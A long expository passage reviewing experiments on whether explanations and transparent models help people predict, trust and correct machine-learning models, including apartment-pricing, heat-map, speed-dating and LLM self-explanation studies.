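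Even the evidence for the two successes is a little weak. Hase and Bansal grouped their results once by task and once by type of test, which makes 20 comparisons, and about one of those would be expected to be significant by chance. The study also had no group that saw the examples twice without explanations, so some of the improvement could have come from practice. Practice can't explain why most of the scores barely rose, though, and any gain from it would further weaken the case for the other explanation methods. Still, the confidence intervals are wide enough that some of those methods may have helped without the study detecting it.

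One of the film reviews shows that an explanation can be accurate and still fail a counterfactual test. The model rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's rule was that the word "bittersweet" makes a positive rating very likely. The edited review replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. The rule no longer applied, so people could not use it to predict that the rating would become negative. Across all the explanation methods, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

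Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's output. Their ratings did not predict whether they would get the counterfactual question right. For film reviews, accuracy at a rating of 5 differed from accuracy at a rating of 4 by somewhere between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points.

### Predicting well and naming the wrong rule

Baer and colleagues removed more shortcuts in their heat-map experiment with 200 people. Participants saw jagged lines that the simulated AI sorted into Class A and Class B. Each line contained one decisive stretch, a peak for Class A or a valley for Class B, among random peaks and valleys of about the same size. A heat map marked where the decisive stretch was but not whether it was a peak or a valley, so it didn't give away the answer. Participants couldn't rely on knowledge of the world either.

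Each person practised on 20 lines, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then predicted its answers for 20 more without feedback. A quarter of the participants saw fully correct heat maps. For the others, the researchers moved the highlighted region sideways until it covered only 85, 70 or 55% of the decisive stretch. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI had used.

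| Correctness of the heat maps | Average accuracy | Named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. Compared with fully correct heat maps, accuracy was 15 percentage points lower at 70% correctness and 17 points lower at 55%. It fell by 8 points between 85% and 70% correctness. Between 70% and 55%, the researchers could rule out a further fall of 10 points or more. The change from 100% to 85% was inconclusive and could be anything from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 2.

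Participants were split in a way that the averages don't show. With fully correct heat maps, 23 of 51 people predicted at least 16 of the 20 answers, while many others did about as well as a coin toss. With heat maps that were 70% or 55% correct, nobody predicted more than 15. Poorer explanations reduced the number of people who worked out how to do the task, rather than making everyone slightly worse.

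Of the 23 people who predicted well with fully correct heat maps, 12 named the right pattern, 9 named a wrong one, and 2 reported no pattern. So roughly half could not correctly state the rule they were supposed to have learned.

The participants may have learned to respond to the shape under the coloured region without forming a correct idea of how the AI decided, or they may have known the rule and found it hard to put into words, as people often do with skills. Baer and colleagues asked only one open question about the rule, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

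Naming the right pattern also did not guarantee accurate predictions. Of the 17 people who named it with heat maps that were 85% correct, only 8 predicted at least 16 answers. Some of this gap may be noise, since a short answer that mentioned "peaks" could count as correct. People's own sense of understanding was a worse guide than either measure. In the group with the least correct heat maps, 37% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although the group overall barely beat chance.

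### Language models that explain themselves

Large language models can explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Researchers distinguish chain-of-thought explanations, which the model writes while working towards its answer, from post-hoc explanations, which it writes afterwards. Neither kind necessarily reflects the computation that produced the answer, but an explanation might still help people predict what the model will do next.

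*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applied counterfactual simulation to the explanations models give for their own answers. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. In one real case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that people there do not commonly eat pork. It then answered "no" when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there.

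Chen and colleagues paid people to judge what each explanation implied about the model's answers to related questions. On tasks with two possible answers, the model gave the implied answer about 80% of the time. It was no more likely to do so when people found the explanation more convincing. The study did not have people predict answers without an explanation, so the 80% does not show how much the explanations helped.

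Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added that comparison. Their 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a follow-up question, first without GPT-4's explanation and then with it. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study used 100 follow-up questions of each of seven kinds, so the gain is about 14 more right answers out of 700, which could well be chance. Confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

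For some follow-up questions, explanations could do little to improve people's predictions. When the question changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", people predicted GPT-4's answer correctly 82% of the time without an explanation, and many got such questions right by assuming that GPT-4 would repeat its answer. In other cases the explanation misled them. One person wrote that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, so it would also judge police officers to be in danger. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a plausible detail in an explanation that had no bearing on GPT-4's next answer.

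### Language models as stand-ins for participants

Hong and Roth also gave the prediction task to two language models, one weaker and one stronger, and these gained far more from the explanations than people did. Their later study, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), used GPT-5 mini to predict how three small open models would answer questions about a passage of text, given each model's answer to another question about the same passage.

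| Study | Predictor | Change in accuracy with explanations, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and Roth, yes-or-no questions | 28 people | +2 |
| Same study | Weaker language model | +30 to +32 |
| Same study | Stronger language model | +15 to +16 |
| Hong and Roth, questions about passages | GPT-5 mini, post-hoc explanations | +3 to +4 |
| Same study | GPT-5 mini, chain-of-thought explanations | +18 to +24 |

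The comparison between people and language models is inexact because people saw only GPT-4's explanations, while the figures for the language models average over explanations from three models. The scoring may also exaggerate the gap. Before it saw explanations, the weaker language model scored 40.5% on one set of yes-or-no questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing. It could apparently decline to predict, which seems to have counted as an error, whereas people had to guess every time. Some of the model's gain may therefore come from predicting more often rather than more accurately.

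Even so, a researcher who had used only language models would have concluded that the explanations were very helpful, which the human data don't support. The language model's individual predictions also differed from people's. They matched on about 60% of the questions that people answered, with or without explanations, compared with the 50% expected if both had guessed at random.

Chen and colleagues had found better agreement. On yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 agreed with people almost as well as people agreed with one another (0.49 against 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But their task was narrower, since it involved only judging what an explanation logically implies. Even if a language model can stand in for a person on that kind of inference, it may be a poor substitute when the task is to guess how another system will behave.

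A language model can also use information that people would miss or find tiring to read. Chen and colleagues similarly argue that a printout of all of a model's internal numbers would be a perfectly faithful explanation, and a computer could use it to reproduce every output, but no person could predict anything from it.

Hong and Roth later had GPT-5 mini predict one model's answers from a different model's chain of thought. Reasoning written by Llama 3 improved predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18. About three quarters of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage and the question, which would help predict any competent model's answers, and the remaining quarter was specific to Llama 3.

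This resembles answer leakage, even though the explanation and the test used different questions. One question was when the "Office of Eastern Medicine" was founded. The passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, and the model's chain of thought included this fact. GPT-5 mini had predicted a founding date, but when given the chain of thought, it correctly predicted that the model would give no answer. The chain of thought provided information about the passage but perhaps very little about the model.

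The two studies also disagree about which explanations are useful. In the earlier one, post-hoc explanations helped language models slightly more than chains of thought, while in the later one they helped far less. The questions, the explained models and the predictors all differed, so it's not clear why the results disagree. A result from one combination of these probably doesn't show how useful a type of explanation is in general.

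Automated predictors can still save effort by helping researchers choose which explanation methods to test with people. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* proposes running an algorithm through the participants' task first. A researcher with four candidate methods might keep the two with which the algorithm is most accurate and test only those with people. Researchers would still use the human study to determine whether the explanations help. The screening could, however, discard a method that would have helped people but did not help the algorithm.

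### Whether a good predictor understands the model

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues treat a small simulation error as a sign that people understand how the model works, and Hase and Bansal draw the same conclusion when people can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. This is reasonable, because a person who can predict a model on many unfamiliar cases, with no other help, must have learned something about it. Baer and colleagues are more cautious and defend prediction as one of several abilities that make up understanding. They argue that if an explanation doesn't help people predict the model even in a simple, controlled task, it is unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

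For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether prediction amounts to understanding. A field worker applying a decision rule without a computer needs to get the same output as the rule, and simulation tests whether they can.

The case against inferring understanding from good predictions is that people can predict well without understanding much. In the experiment by Slack and colleagues, participants who followed the worksheet often reproduced the neural network's output, but they handled a small change poorly, which suggests that few of them could have explained what the network was doing. People can also predict well from their knowledge of the world, as participants may have done with the black-box apartment models. In Baer's study, nine of the participants who predicted best described a rule that the AI did not use.

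People can also understand a model and still predict its output badly. Someone looking at the eight-feature apartment formula may know what each coefficient means but get the sum wrong, because it involves eight multiplications and some negative numbers. Simulation error in dollars therefore partly measures skill at arithmetic. Asking whether a longer time on the market would raise or lower the predicted price would test much of the same knowledge without the calculation.

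It seems reasonable to infer understanding from correct predictions only when a test rules out easier ways to get the right answer. Hase and Bansal control for leakage and for knowledge of the correct answers, and counterfactual questions make it harder to succeed by following steps mechanically. The apartment experiments have no counterfactual test and do not control for knowledge of the market. Their results are strong evidence that people can predict the output of a two-feature formula when they can see it, but weaker evidence about how well they understand it.

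## Following the model when it is right

A person may know exactly what a model will predict and still not use the prediction. On the ten ordinary apartments, ignoring the prediction was usually a mistake, because the model's predictions were generally closer to the selling prices than people's own estimates. One hope for interpretable models is that people who can see how a model works will be more willing to use its predictions when they are good.

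The model was right only on average, though. It predicted $1.3 million for one of the ten apartments, which had sold for $999,000. Copying the model would have given a poor answer for that apartment, even though copying it for all ten would have been more accurate than what most people did.

### Deviation, prediction error and weight of advice

Deviation, |*m* − *u*|, and prediction error, |*a* − *u*|, measure how far a person's final price is from the model's prediction and from the selling price. The third apartment experiment added weight of advice, which also uses the price that the person gave before seeing the prediction. With *u*₁ for that first answer and *u*₂ for the final one, the formula is

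|*u*₂ − *u*₁| / |*m* − *u*₁|

This is the share of the distance from the first answer to the model's prediction that the person moves after seeing it.

These measures can rank the same two people in opposite orders. Suppose the model predicts $1.5 million for an apartment that sold for $1.3 million. Ana first says $1.0 million and moves to $1.3 million after seeing the prediction. Ben first says $1.4 million and keeps that estimate.

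| | First answer | Final answer | Weight of advice | Deviation | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $1.0 million | $1.3 million | 0.6 | $0.2 million | 0 |
| Ben | $1.4 million | $1.4 million | 0 | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |

Ben followed the model more closely than Ana did when measured by deviation, but when measured by weight of advice, he ignored it and she moved most of the way toward its answer. Deviation can't distinguish someone who takes the model's advice from someone who already agreed with it, which is the main reason to ask for a first answer.

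Weight of advice is undefined when the first answer equals the model's prediction, because the formula then divides by zero, and it is unstable when the two are close. It also measures only the size of the change in a person's answer, not its direction. If Ben had dropped from $1.4 million to $1.2 million, his weight would have been 2, which would suggest that he relied very heavily on the model even though he moved away from it.

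### Little difference on ordinary apartments

These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments, with prices in the second experiment again a tenth of those in the others:

| | Deviation, experiment 1 | Deviation, experiment 2 | Deviation, experiment 3 | Weight of advice, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, two features | $155,000 | $14,000 | $123,000 | 0.64 |
| Clear, eight features | $164,000 | $16,000 | $125,000 | 0.64 |
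| Black box, two features | $144,000 | $14,000 | $142,000 | 0.55 |
| Black box, eight features | $151,000 | $14,000 | $131,000 | 0.60 |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues expected people to follow the clear two-feature model more closely than the black-box eight-feature one, but none of the three experiments found a significant difference. In the first, people deviated slightly more from the clear model than from the black-box one (t(994) = 0.67, p = 0.5). The second gave much the same result (t(594) = 0.49, p = 0.63). In the third, people followed the clear model more closely on average, but the difference was not significant for deviation (p = 0.38) or for weight of advice (p = 0.21).

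People predicted more accurately with a model than without one. In the first experiment, average prediction errors ranged from $232,000 to $248,000 in the four conditions with a model, compared with $331,000 in the baseline. Copying the model would have reduced the error to about $180,000, so people achieved roughly three fifths of the available improvement. In the second experiment, the errors were $22,000 to $26,000 with a model and $31,000 without one, while the model's error was about $18,000.

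People with the clear eight-feature model had the largest errors in both experiments, though in the first the gap between the best and worst of the four conditions was only $16,000, or a little over 1% of the average price. If seeing the coefficients had persuaded people to trust the model fully, their errors would have fallen by more than $50,000.

### Saying one thing and doing another

Participants rated their confidence in each prediction on a scale from "I'm confident the model got it wrong" to "I'm confident the model ...". In the first experiment, they rated the clear two-feature model a quarter of a point higher than the black-box eight-feature model, a statistically significant difference (t(994) = 4.27, p < 0.001).

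The difference in confidence was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. In the second experiment, it fell to 0.07 and was no longer significant. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had not pre-registered a hypothesis about confidence, so the first result may well have been a fluke. Either way, a researcher who had run only the first experiment and asked only about confidence would have concluded that simplicity and transparency increase reliance on the model, which participants' price predictions don't support.

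### A first answer the model has not touched

For the third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the original New York prices and recruited 1,000 new people, dropping one who reported technical trouble. The experiment had the usual four conditions plus a fifth, with about 200 people in each.

Measuring weight of advice requires a first answer that the model has not influenced. In the pilot, participants estimated an apartment's price, saw the model and its prediction, revised their estimate, and went on to the next apartment. This procedure failed because people with the clear two-feature model were apparently already using its formula in their first answers.

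That would have ruined the comparison. A person who has learned the model's formula behaves like Ben, starting near the prediction and barely moving, so their weight of advice shows little or no influence. A person with a black box behaves more like Ana. The clear model would have appeared to influence people less because they had already learned so much from it.

The full experiment therefore collected every first answer before anyone met the model:

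1. Participants priced three training apartments and learned what each had sold for. The instructions didn't mention a model.
2. They priced all twelve test apartments on their own, in random order.
3. The experiment introduced the model, and they went through the same twelve apartments again. Each time they saw their first answer, then the model's prediction, and then gave a final price.

To keep the session short, the researchers did not ask people to guess the model's output or rate their confidence. They also left out the no-model baseline, because everyone's first answers served as a baseline.

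The average weights exclude cases where the participant's first answer equalled the model's prediction. This could bias a comparison if it removed more cases from one condition than another, but these matches were about equally common in all conditions.

The fifth condition showed the same information as the black-box eight-feature condition, except that the box was labeled "Human Expert" instead of "Model". Jennifer Logg had found that people who know nothing about a prediction's quality follow it more closely when it seems to come from a computer than from a person. The label made no detectable difference here. The average weight was 0.61 for the "expert" and 0.60 for the model (p = 0.70), and the deviations were $127,000 and $131,000 (p = 0.66).

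Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that their result differs from Logg's because their participants gained experience with the predictions over twelve apartments. This is possible, but the experience was limited. Participants learned actual selling prices only for the three training apartments, before they saw the model, so they could judge its predictions only against their own sense of the market.

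### What a non-significant result can rule out

A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with no difference between two conditions. The data are usually compatible with a range of differences too, so the result does not show that the conditions have the same effect. The width of that range depends on the number of people and how much their answers vary.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues planned the first experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in deviation, which means a lower chance of detecting smaller ones. Since $50,000 is about a third of the average deviation, failing to detect a difference would, on its own, be weak evidence that transparency and simplicity don't matter.

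The first experiment was more sensitive than planned. Its averages and test statistics imply a standard error of roughly $7,000 for this comparison, which would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about $20,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from people following the clear two-feature model about $9,000 more closely to about $18,000 less closely. The apartments sold for $1.2 million on average, so this is good evidence against a large benefit, though a benefit of a few thousand dollars remains possible.

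The same calculation for the third experiment leaves more room for a benefit from the clear model. The interval runs from predictions about $25,000 closer to the clear model to about $10,000 further away. For weight of advice, it runs from about −0.02 to 0.10. A gain of 0.10 would mean that people moved an extra tenth of the way towards the model's prediction, which many designers would welcome.

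The pre-registered comparison also leaves out half of the participants. When all the clear conditions are set against all the black-box ones, the results are less tidy than the headline of "no difference":

- In the first experiment, people deviated about $12,000 more from clear models than from black boxes (p = 0.016).
- In the second, the difference was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.07).
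- In the third, people deviated about $12,000 less from clear models (p = 0.041) and gave them more weight, 0.64 against about 0.58 (p = 0.001).

These figures come from the study's appendix, and none is from a test of a pre-registered hypothesis about following the model. Because there were several outcomes and several experiments, one or two of the results could be due to chance. But the result for weight of advice is fairly strong and suggests that transparency can make people follow a model more closely under some conditions.

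It's not clear why the direction changed. One possible explanation is that people were pulled toward their own guesses, which stayed on the screen in the first two experiments. But people with the clear two-feature model made the most accurate guesses, so this pull should have brought them closest to the model, and it didn't. Another explanation, which is speculative, is that visible coefficients may impress people more when they have no track record to go on, as in the third experiment, than when they have watched the model miss ten prices in training. The third experiment can't identify the cause because it changed the training, the order of the steps and the guessing all at once.

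The third experiment also failed to reproduce a pattern that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had noticed when looking back at the first two. In those experiments, people followed the clear eight-feature model least closely (p = 0.018 and p = 0.012), which the researchers took as a sign that too much information gets in the way. In the third, that model's weight of advice was tied for the highest.

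### Changing the accuracy instead

The apartment experiments hold accuracy constant, so they can't show how much people would respond to a change in it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied this in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*. They separated a model's stated accuracy (the figure its makers report after testing it on other data) from its observed accuracy (how often it is right on the cases a user has seen).

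Yin and colleagues had participants read about real speed dates and predict whether one person would want to see the other again. Participants then saw a model's yes-or-no prediction and could change their answer. Because a yes-or-no answer can't move part of the way toward the model's, the study measured how often answers matched or switched. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the model's. Like deviation, it includes cases where people agreed with the model from the start. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the model's answer. It is the yes-or-no equivalent of weight of advice.

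Suppose someone judges 20 dates, initially disagrees with the model on six, and switches to the model's answer on three of those. The agreement fraction is 17 out of 20, or 0.85, and the switch fraction is 3 out of 6, or 0.5.

In the first experiment, 1,994 people judged the same 40 dates with the same model predictions. Only the model's stated accuracy varied. It was 60, 70, 90 or 95%, or was not given. The stated figures were true, because the researchers had built four models with these accuracies on 500 other cases and picked dates on which all four gave the same answers. This is the same prediction-matched design as before, with an accuracy figure in place of the coefficients.

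Halfway through, a screen showed each person their own accuracy so far and the model's, which was always 80%. Before that screen, people followed models with a stated accuracy of 90 or 95% more often than other models. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation in switch fractions before the screen and 1.4% afterwards. Half of the participants could earn ten cents for each correct answer, up to $4 on top of a flat $1.50, but the bonus had no detectable effect.

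By a similar calculation, transparency accounted for about 0.6% of the variation in deviation in the first apartment experiment and about 1.3% of the variation in weight of advice in the third. The tasks are too different for a close comparison, but once people had seen the dating model at work, its advertised accuracy seems to have influenced them about as little as visible coefficients influenced participants in the apartment experiments.

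Observed accuracy is harder to vary, because a more accurate model has to give different predictions, so people in different conditions no longer react to the same advice. Yin and colleagues solved this in an experiment with 1,042 people by varying the model's accuracy only on the first 20 dates. The model was right on 55, 80 or 100% of those, and people saw the score. Everyone then received identical predictions for the last 20 dates, and the researchers compared how often people followed the model on those alone.

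People who had seen the model perform better followed it more, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90% (p < 10⁻⁸ for the switch fraction in both cases).

In the second experiment, with 757 people, a stated accuracy of 90% rather than 60% made no significant difference once people had seen the model score 55%. The third experiment compared 90% with 50% and found an effect, even among people who had seen a score of 55%. The second experiment's gap was probably too narrow for an effect to show up with that many people, so its non-significant result does not show that seeing a model perform badly cancels the effect of a high stated accuracy.

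Some people probably judged the model against their own score. In the first experiment, people agreed with the model more often after the feedback screen, even when its stated accuracy was 95% and the screen showed only 80%. Most people had just learned that the model did better than they did, since only 68 of the 1,994 participants had matched or beaten it. Yin and colleagues found this by exploring the data afterwards. However, when the stated accuracy was 90% and the observed accuracy was 55%, people who had done worse than the model did not clearly follow it more.

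### When accuracy and explanations both vary

In the tweet experiment by Papenmeier and colleagues, which varied both factors, people classified the same 15 tweets with and without the classifier. This makes it possible to see how often people who had been wrong switched to the classifier's correct answer:

| Classifier's accuracy | Words that drove the decision | Random words | No highlighting |
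|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 32% | 19% | 26% |
| 76% | 27% | 19% | 33% |
| 3% | 17% | 25% | 33% |

Faithful highlighting has no consistent advantage over no highlighting. The figures are noisy because the 286 valid participants were split across nine conditions, with about 32 in each, and because the worst classifier was almost never right, which left few correct predictions to follow.

People's reported trust also differed from their behaviour. Highlighting lowered self-reported trust in the 97%-accurate classifier from 3.0 to 2.7 on a five-point scale. Yet people who had first answered correctly switched to the classifier's wrong answer 36% of the time with faithful highlighting and 6% without it. This difference is significant, but it rests on very few answers, because the classifier was so accurate that each person had only one chance to be misled. Papenmeier and colleagues call their behavioural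 results ambiguous and want further validation of the measure.

In the dating experiments, by contrast, self-reported trust and behaviour rose and fell together. This may be because accuracy gives people a reason both to follow a model and to say they trust it, while an explanation may change one without the other. Accuracy can also affect unrelated judgements. The 3% classifier always gave the opposite answer to the 97% one, so the two were equally predictable, but without highlighting people rated the predictability of the 3% classifier at 2.1 and that of the 97% classifier at 3.2.

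A more recent experiment again used numerical answers and measured deviation. In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) asked 218 people to rate, from 0 to 100%, how well six applicants suited a job as an insurance and finance clerk. Each participant saw the applicants' CVs and an algorithm's scores. Three scores were accurate, judged against ratings from six graduate students in organisational psychology, and the other three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart of how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered each score.

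People deviated less from the accurate scores than from the inaccurate ones. Hunsicker and colleagues count this as trusting behaviour, but they didn't ask for a first answer, so the result has the same weakness as Ben's. Someone who ignored the algorithm and rated every applicant correctly would match the accurate scores and deviate a lot from the inaccurate ones.

Comparing people with and without the charts avoids this problem, because both groups saw the same scores. The charts increased people's sense that they understood the algorithm, from 2.6 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. The charts had little effect on how closely people followed accurate scores, but when the scores were too low, people with the charts stayed closer to them than people without.

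## Detecting and correcting the model's mistakes

In three of the four apartment experiments, people who could see the model's formula were worse at noticing and overruling its mistakes than people who couldn't, unless a message on the screen warned them to be careful. These results count against a common argument for showing people how a model works, which is that it helps them notice when the model is wrong and overrule it.

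Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had suspected the reverse, that a clear model would help people catch its mistakes. They made no firm prediction before the first experiment, because they could see an argument each way. Understanding a model may make someone better equipped to spot its errors, but it may also lead them to follow the model more closely.

The researchers measured correction by deviation, the gap between a participant's price estimate and the model's. When the model badly overprices an apartment, a large deviation is supposed to show that the participant noticed the mistake and adjusted for it.

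### A formula that overpays for bathrooms

The researchers needed apartments on which the model would be badly wrong in a way that a layperson could spot. To find them, they examined the model's formula, which adds $350,000 to the predicted price for every bathroom. That works well enough when extra bathrooms come with extra bedrooms. But the formula doesn't include the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so a third bathroom in a tiny apartment adds as much as a second one in a family home.

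They invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature formula gives

3 × 350,000 + 726 × 1,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000

With a single bathroom, the same apartment would come to $816,000.

The other unusual apartment was real, with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet. The two-feature formula gives a price of $1,190,000, but the apartment had sold for $649,000. Participants in the first two experiments had some reason to doubt that prediction, because they had learned in training that a 750-square-foot apartment with one bedroom and one bathroom sold for $849,000.

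Both unusual apartments came last, to protect people's trust in the model on the ordinary ones. Because the sales data offered no unusual apartment that both models mispriced alike, each of the two allows some comparisons and rules out others:

| | Real, two bathrooms | Invented, three bathrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Price displayed by the two-feature model | $1.2 million | $1.5 million |
| Price displayed by the eight-feature model | $1.1 million | $1.5 million |
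| Selling price | $649,000 | None |
| Can deviation be compared between clear and black box? | Yes, if the number of features is the same | Yes |
| Can deviation be compared between two and eight features? | No | Yes |
| Can prediction error be measured? | Yes | No |

The apartment doesn't exist, so nobody can say exactly how wrong the model's prediction is. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues are confident that the predicted $1.5 million is too high, and the selling prices of the two real apartments of about the same size make that hard to dispute.

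### Worse corrections with a clear model

In the first experiment, people with a clear model stayed closer to the $1.5 million prediction for the invented apartment than people with a black box did (F(1, 994) = 8.81, p = 0.003). The study's tables imply a difference in average deviation of about $37,000, or roughly a fifth of a standard deviation.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had registered a sharper prediction for the second experiment, that clear models would do more harm the odder the apartment was, and the results fit it. On the invented apartment, now priced at about $150,000, people with a clear model stayed about $6,700 closer to the model's prediction (t(594) = −4.16, p < 0.001). The difference was about a third of a standard deviation, so relative to how much people's answers varied, the effect was larger than in the first experiment. On the real apartment, the difference was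 about $1,900 and not significant (p = 0.069). However, the researchers tested each apartment separately and did not report a test of whether the two effects differed.

In every condition with a model, participants priced the real apartment closer to its selling price than the model did, so many of them must have adjusted the model's prediction downward. But they were less accurate than participants in the baseline condition, who had no model (t(1245) = −7.99 in the first experiment and t(745) = −6.41 in the second, both p < 0.001). On the ordinary apartments, having a model made participants more accurate.

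People followed clear models more closely than black boxes only where the predictions were obviously bad. On the ordinary apartments in the first experiment, they deviated slightly more from the clear models, so a general tendency to follow clear models more closely can't explain the result.

### When deviation and prediction error disagree

The results for the real apartment in the first experiment seem to conflict on whether transparency affected how well people corrected the model's mistake. Deviation was about the same for clear and black-box models, differing by roughly $10,000 (F(1, 994) = 1.38, p = 0.24). But prediction error, the distance from the selling price, was clearly larger with a clear model (F(1, 994) = 31.98, p < 0.001), so by that measure transparency did substantial harm.

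For anyone whose answer lies between the selling price and the model's prediction, the two measures are mirror images. Take the two-feature model's displayed price of $1.2 million and the selling price of $649,000:

| Person's final price | Deviation | Prediction error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900,000 | $300,000 | $251,000 | $551,000 |
| $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $351,000 | $551,000 |
| $1,300,000 | $100,000 | $651,000 | $751,000 |

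Between $649,000 and $1.2 million, changing an answer raises either prediction error or deviation and lowers the other by the same amount. If everyone had answered in that range, a large difference in prediction error would have come with an equally large difference in deviation. So some people must have answered outside it, and their answers must have been more common or more extreme in the clear conditions. The person in the last row moved in the wrong direction, but their deviation is the same as for a $100,000 correction.

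The prices people gave for the invented apartment suggest that many went above the model's prediction. Average final prices ranged from $1.25 million to $1.48 million across the four conditions, a difference of $230,000, but the average deviations, calculated from the study's tables, can't have differed by more than about $60,000. Both can be true only if, in the condition with the highest average price, some people overshot $1.5 million by almost as much as others undershot it.

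In training, the displayed predictions had been about $80,000 below the selling prices on average, so an attentive participant might have learned to adjust them upward. But this was true in every condition, so it doesn't explain why people with a clear model would overshoot more.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report both results without discussing how they fit together. Their appendix has tables for deviation on the real apartment but none for prediction error. Their public data would show how many people in each condition priced the apartment above the model's prediction.

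Prediction error seems the better guide here because it compares people's answers with the apartment's sale price. By that measure, people with a clear model did worse on the real apartment in both experiments. In the second experiment, the two measures barely conflict. Both differences were in the direction of harm from the clear model, though only the difference in prediction error was significant (p = 0.008), and the difference in deviation just missed significance (p = 0.069).

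In the second experiment, the published comparison of deviation across all four conditions was significant for this apartment (p = 0.03), but the result is hard to interpret. The two-feature and eight-feature models predicted different prices for the apartment, so some of the difference in deviation may come from the predictions and not from how the experimenters presented the model.

### An experiment in which the effect was missing

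In the third experiment, where people gave their own price estimates before seeing the model, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no sign that transparent models made people worse at correcting mistakes. The difference in deviation was not significant for the real apartment (t(798) = −0.96, p = 0.34) or the invented one (t(798) = −0.19, p = 0.85).

On the invented apartment, people with a clear model stayed closer to the prediction by only about $3,000. The 95% confidence interval runs from about $29,000 closer to about $24,000 further away, so it excludes the $37,000 found in the first experiment. But that earlier figure was uncertain too, with an interval from about $12,000 to $61,000. The effects in the first and third experiments differ by about $34,000, with a standard error of about $18,000, which falls just short of significance. The second experiment also found a larger effect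 than the third, which makes it more likely that something changed in the third.

The third experiment's measure is also a problem, because Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report only deviation on the unusual apartments. In the first experiment, the harm on the real apartment was large when measured by prediction error but not significant when measured by deviation, so the third experiment could have missed a similar harm.

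In this experiment, people followed clear models somewhat more closely than black boxes on ordinary apartments, but not on unusual ones. Taken at face value, this is the best result for clear models in the series, and it is roughly what designers of interpretable models hope for.

### Too much to read, or a number already on the screen

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two causes that could together explain why the effect appeared in the first two experiments and not in the third.

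One possible explanation is information overload. A clear model puts more numbers on the screen, and people busy with them may fail to notice that an apartment has three bathrooms and one bedroom. The researchers use the term to mean a limit on what people attend to in a display, as distinct from the effort of holding things in working memory. In the third experiment, all participants first saw each apartment without a model, so they had a better chance of noticing the odd layouts.

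The other is anchoring, the tendency for people's estimates to shift towards a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, that number was their own guess at the model's prediction. People with the clear two-feature model could guess its predictions well, so they guessed high when it overpriced an apartment. People with a black box guessed lower, apparently because they assumed the model would account for the odd layout. That assumption was wrong, but it gave them a more sensible number to anchor on. In the third experiment, the number on the screen was the person's own first price.

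If anchoring caused most of the harm from transparency, the harm should have been greatest with two features, because those participants guessed the model's predictions best, whereas if overload caused most of it, the harm should have been greater with eight, because the screen was fuller. On the invented apartment, the harm did not differ significantly between two and eight features in either experiment (p = 0.069 in the first and 0.13 in the second). These results don't favour either cause, and both could have contributed.

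The third experiment can't separate the effect of what people had looked at from the effect of which number was on the screen, because it changed both at the same time. The lack of training with the model could also have changed how people treated a suspicious prediction, independently of either of these.

### A warning about the odd layout

For the fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues recruited 800 new people and used a design close to the first, with the original New York prices. They removed the step in which people guessed the model's prediction, so no guess stayed on the screen to act as an anchor. They randomly assigned participants to a clear model or a black box, and to see or not see a warning on the unusual apartments, with about 200 people in each of the four conditions.

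Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues show the warning, which appeared in red, in an earlier version of their paper. People read above the apartment that it had "an unusual combination of # Bedrooms and # Bathrooms", and below it they read a request to take this into consideration when making predictions.

All participants had the two-feature model. The researchers dropped the eight-feature model because the number of features hadn't appeared to matter much for correcting mistakes. Their tables give some reason to doubt this. In the third experiment, average deviation on the invented apartment differed by about $43,000 between the two-feature and eight-feature groups (p = 0.001), a larger difference than transparency made in the first experiment. The tables don't show which group deviated more.

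The experiment was shorter than the earlier ones and went like this:

1. Participants trained on five apartments, in the same way as in the first experiment.
2. They priced five ordinary apartments. For each, they saw the prediction, rated their confidence in it, gave their own price and rated their confidence in that.
3. They did the same for three more apartments. Two were invented, and an ordinary one always came between them.

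One of the invented apartments was the familiar one with three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The other had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet, and the formula gives a price of $1,140,000 for it. The two appeared in random order.

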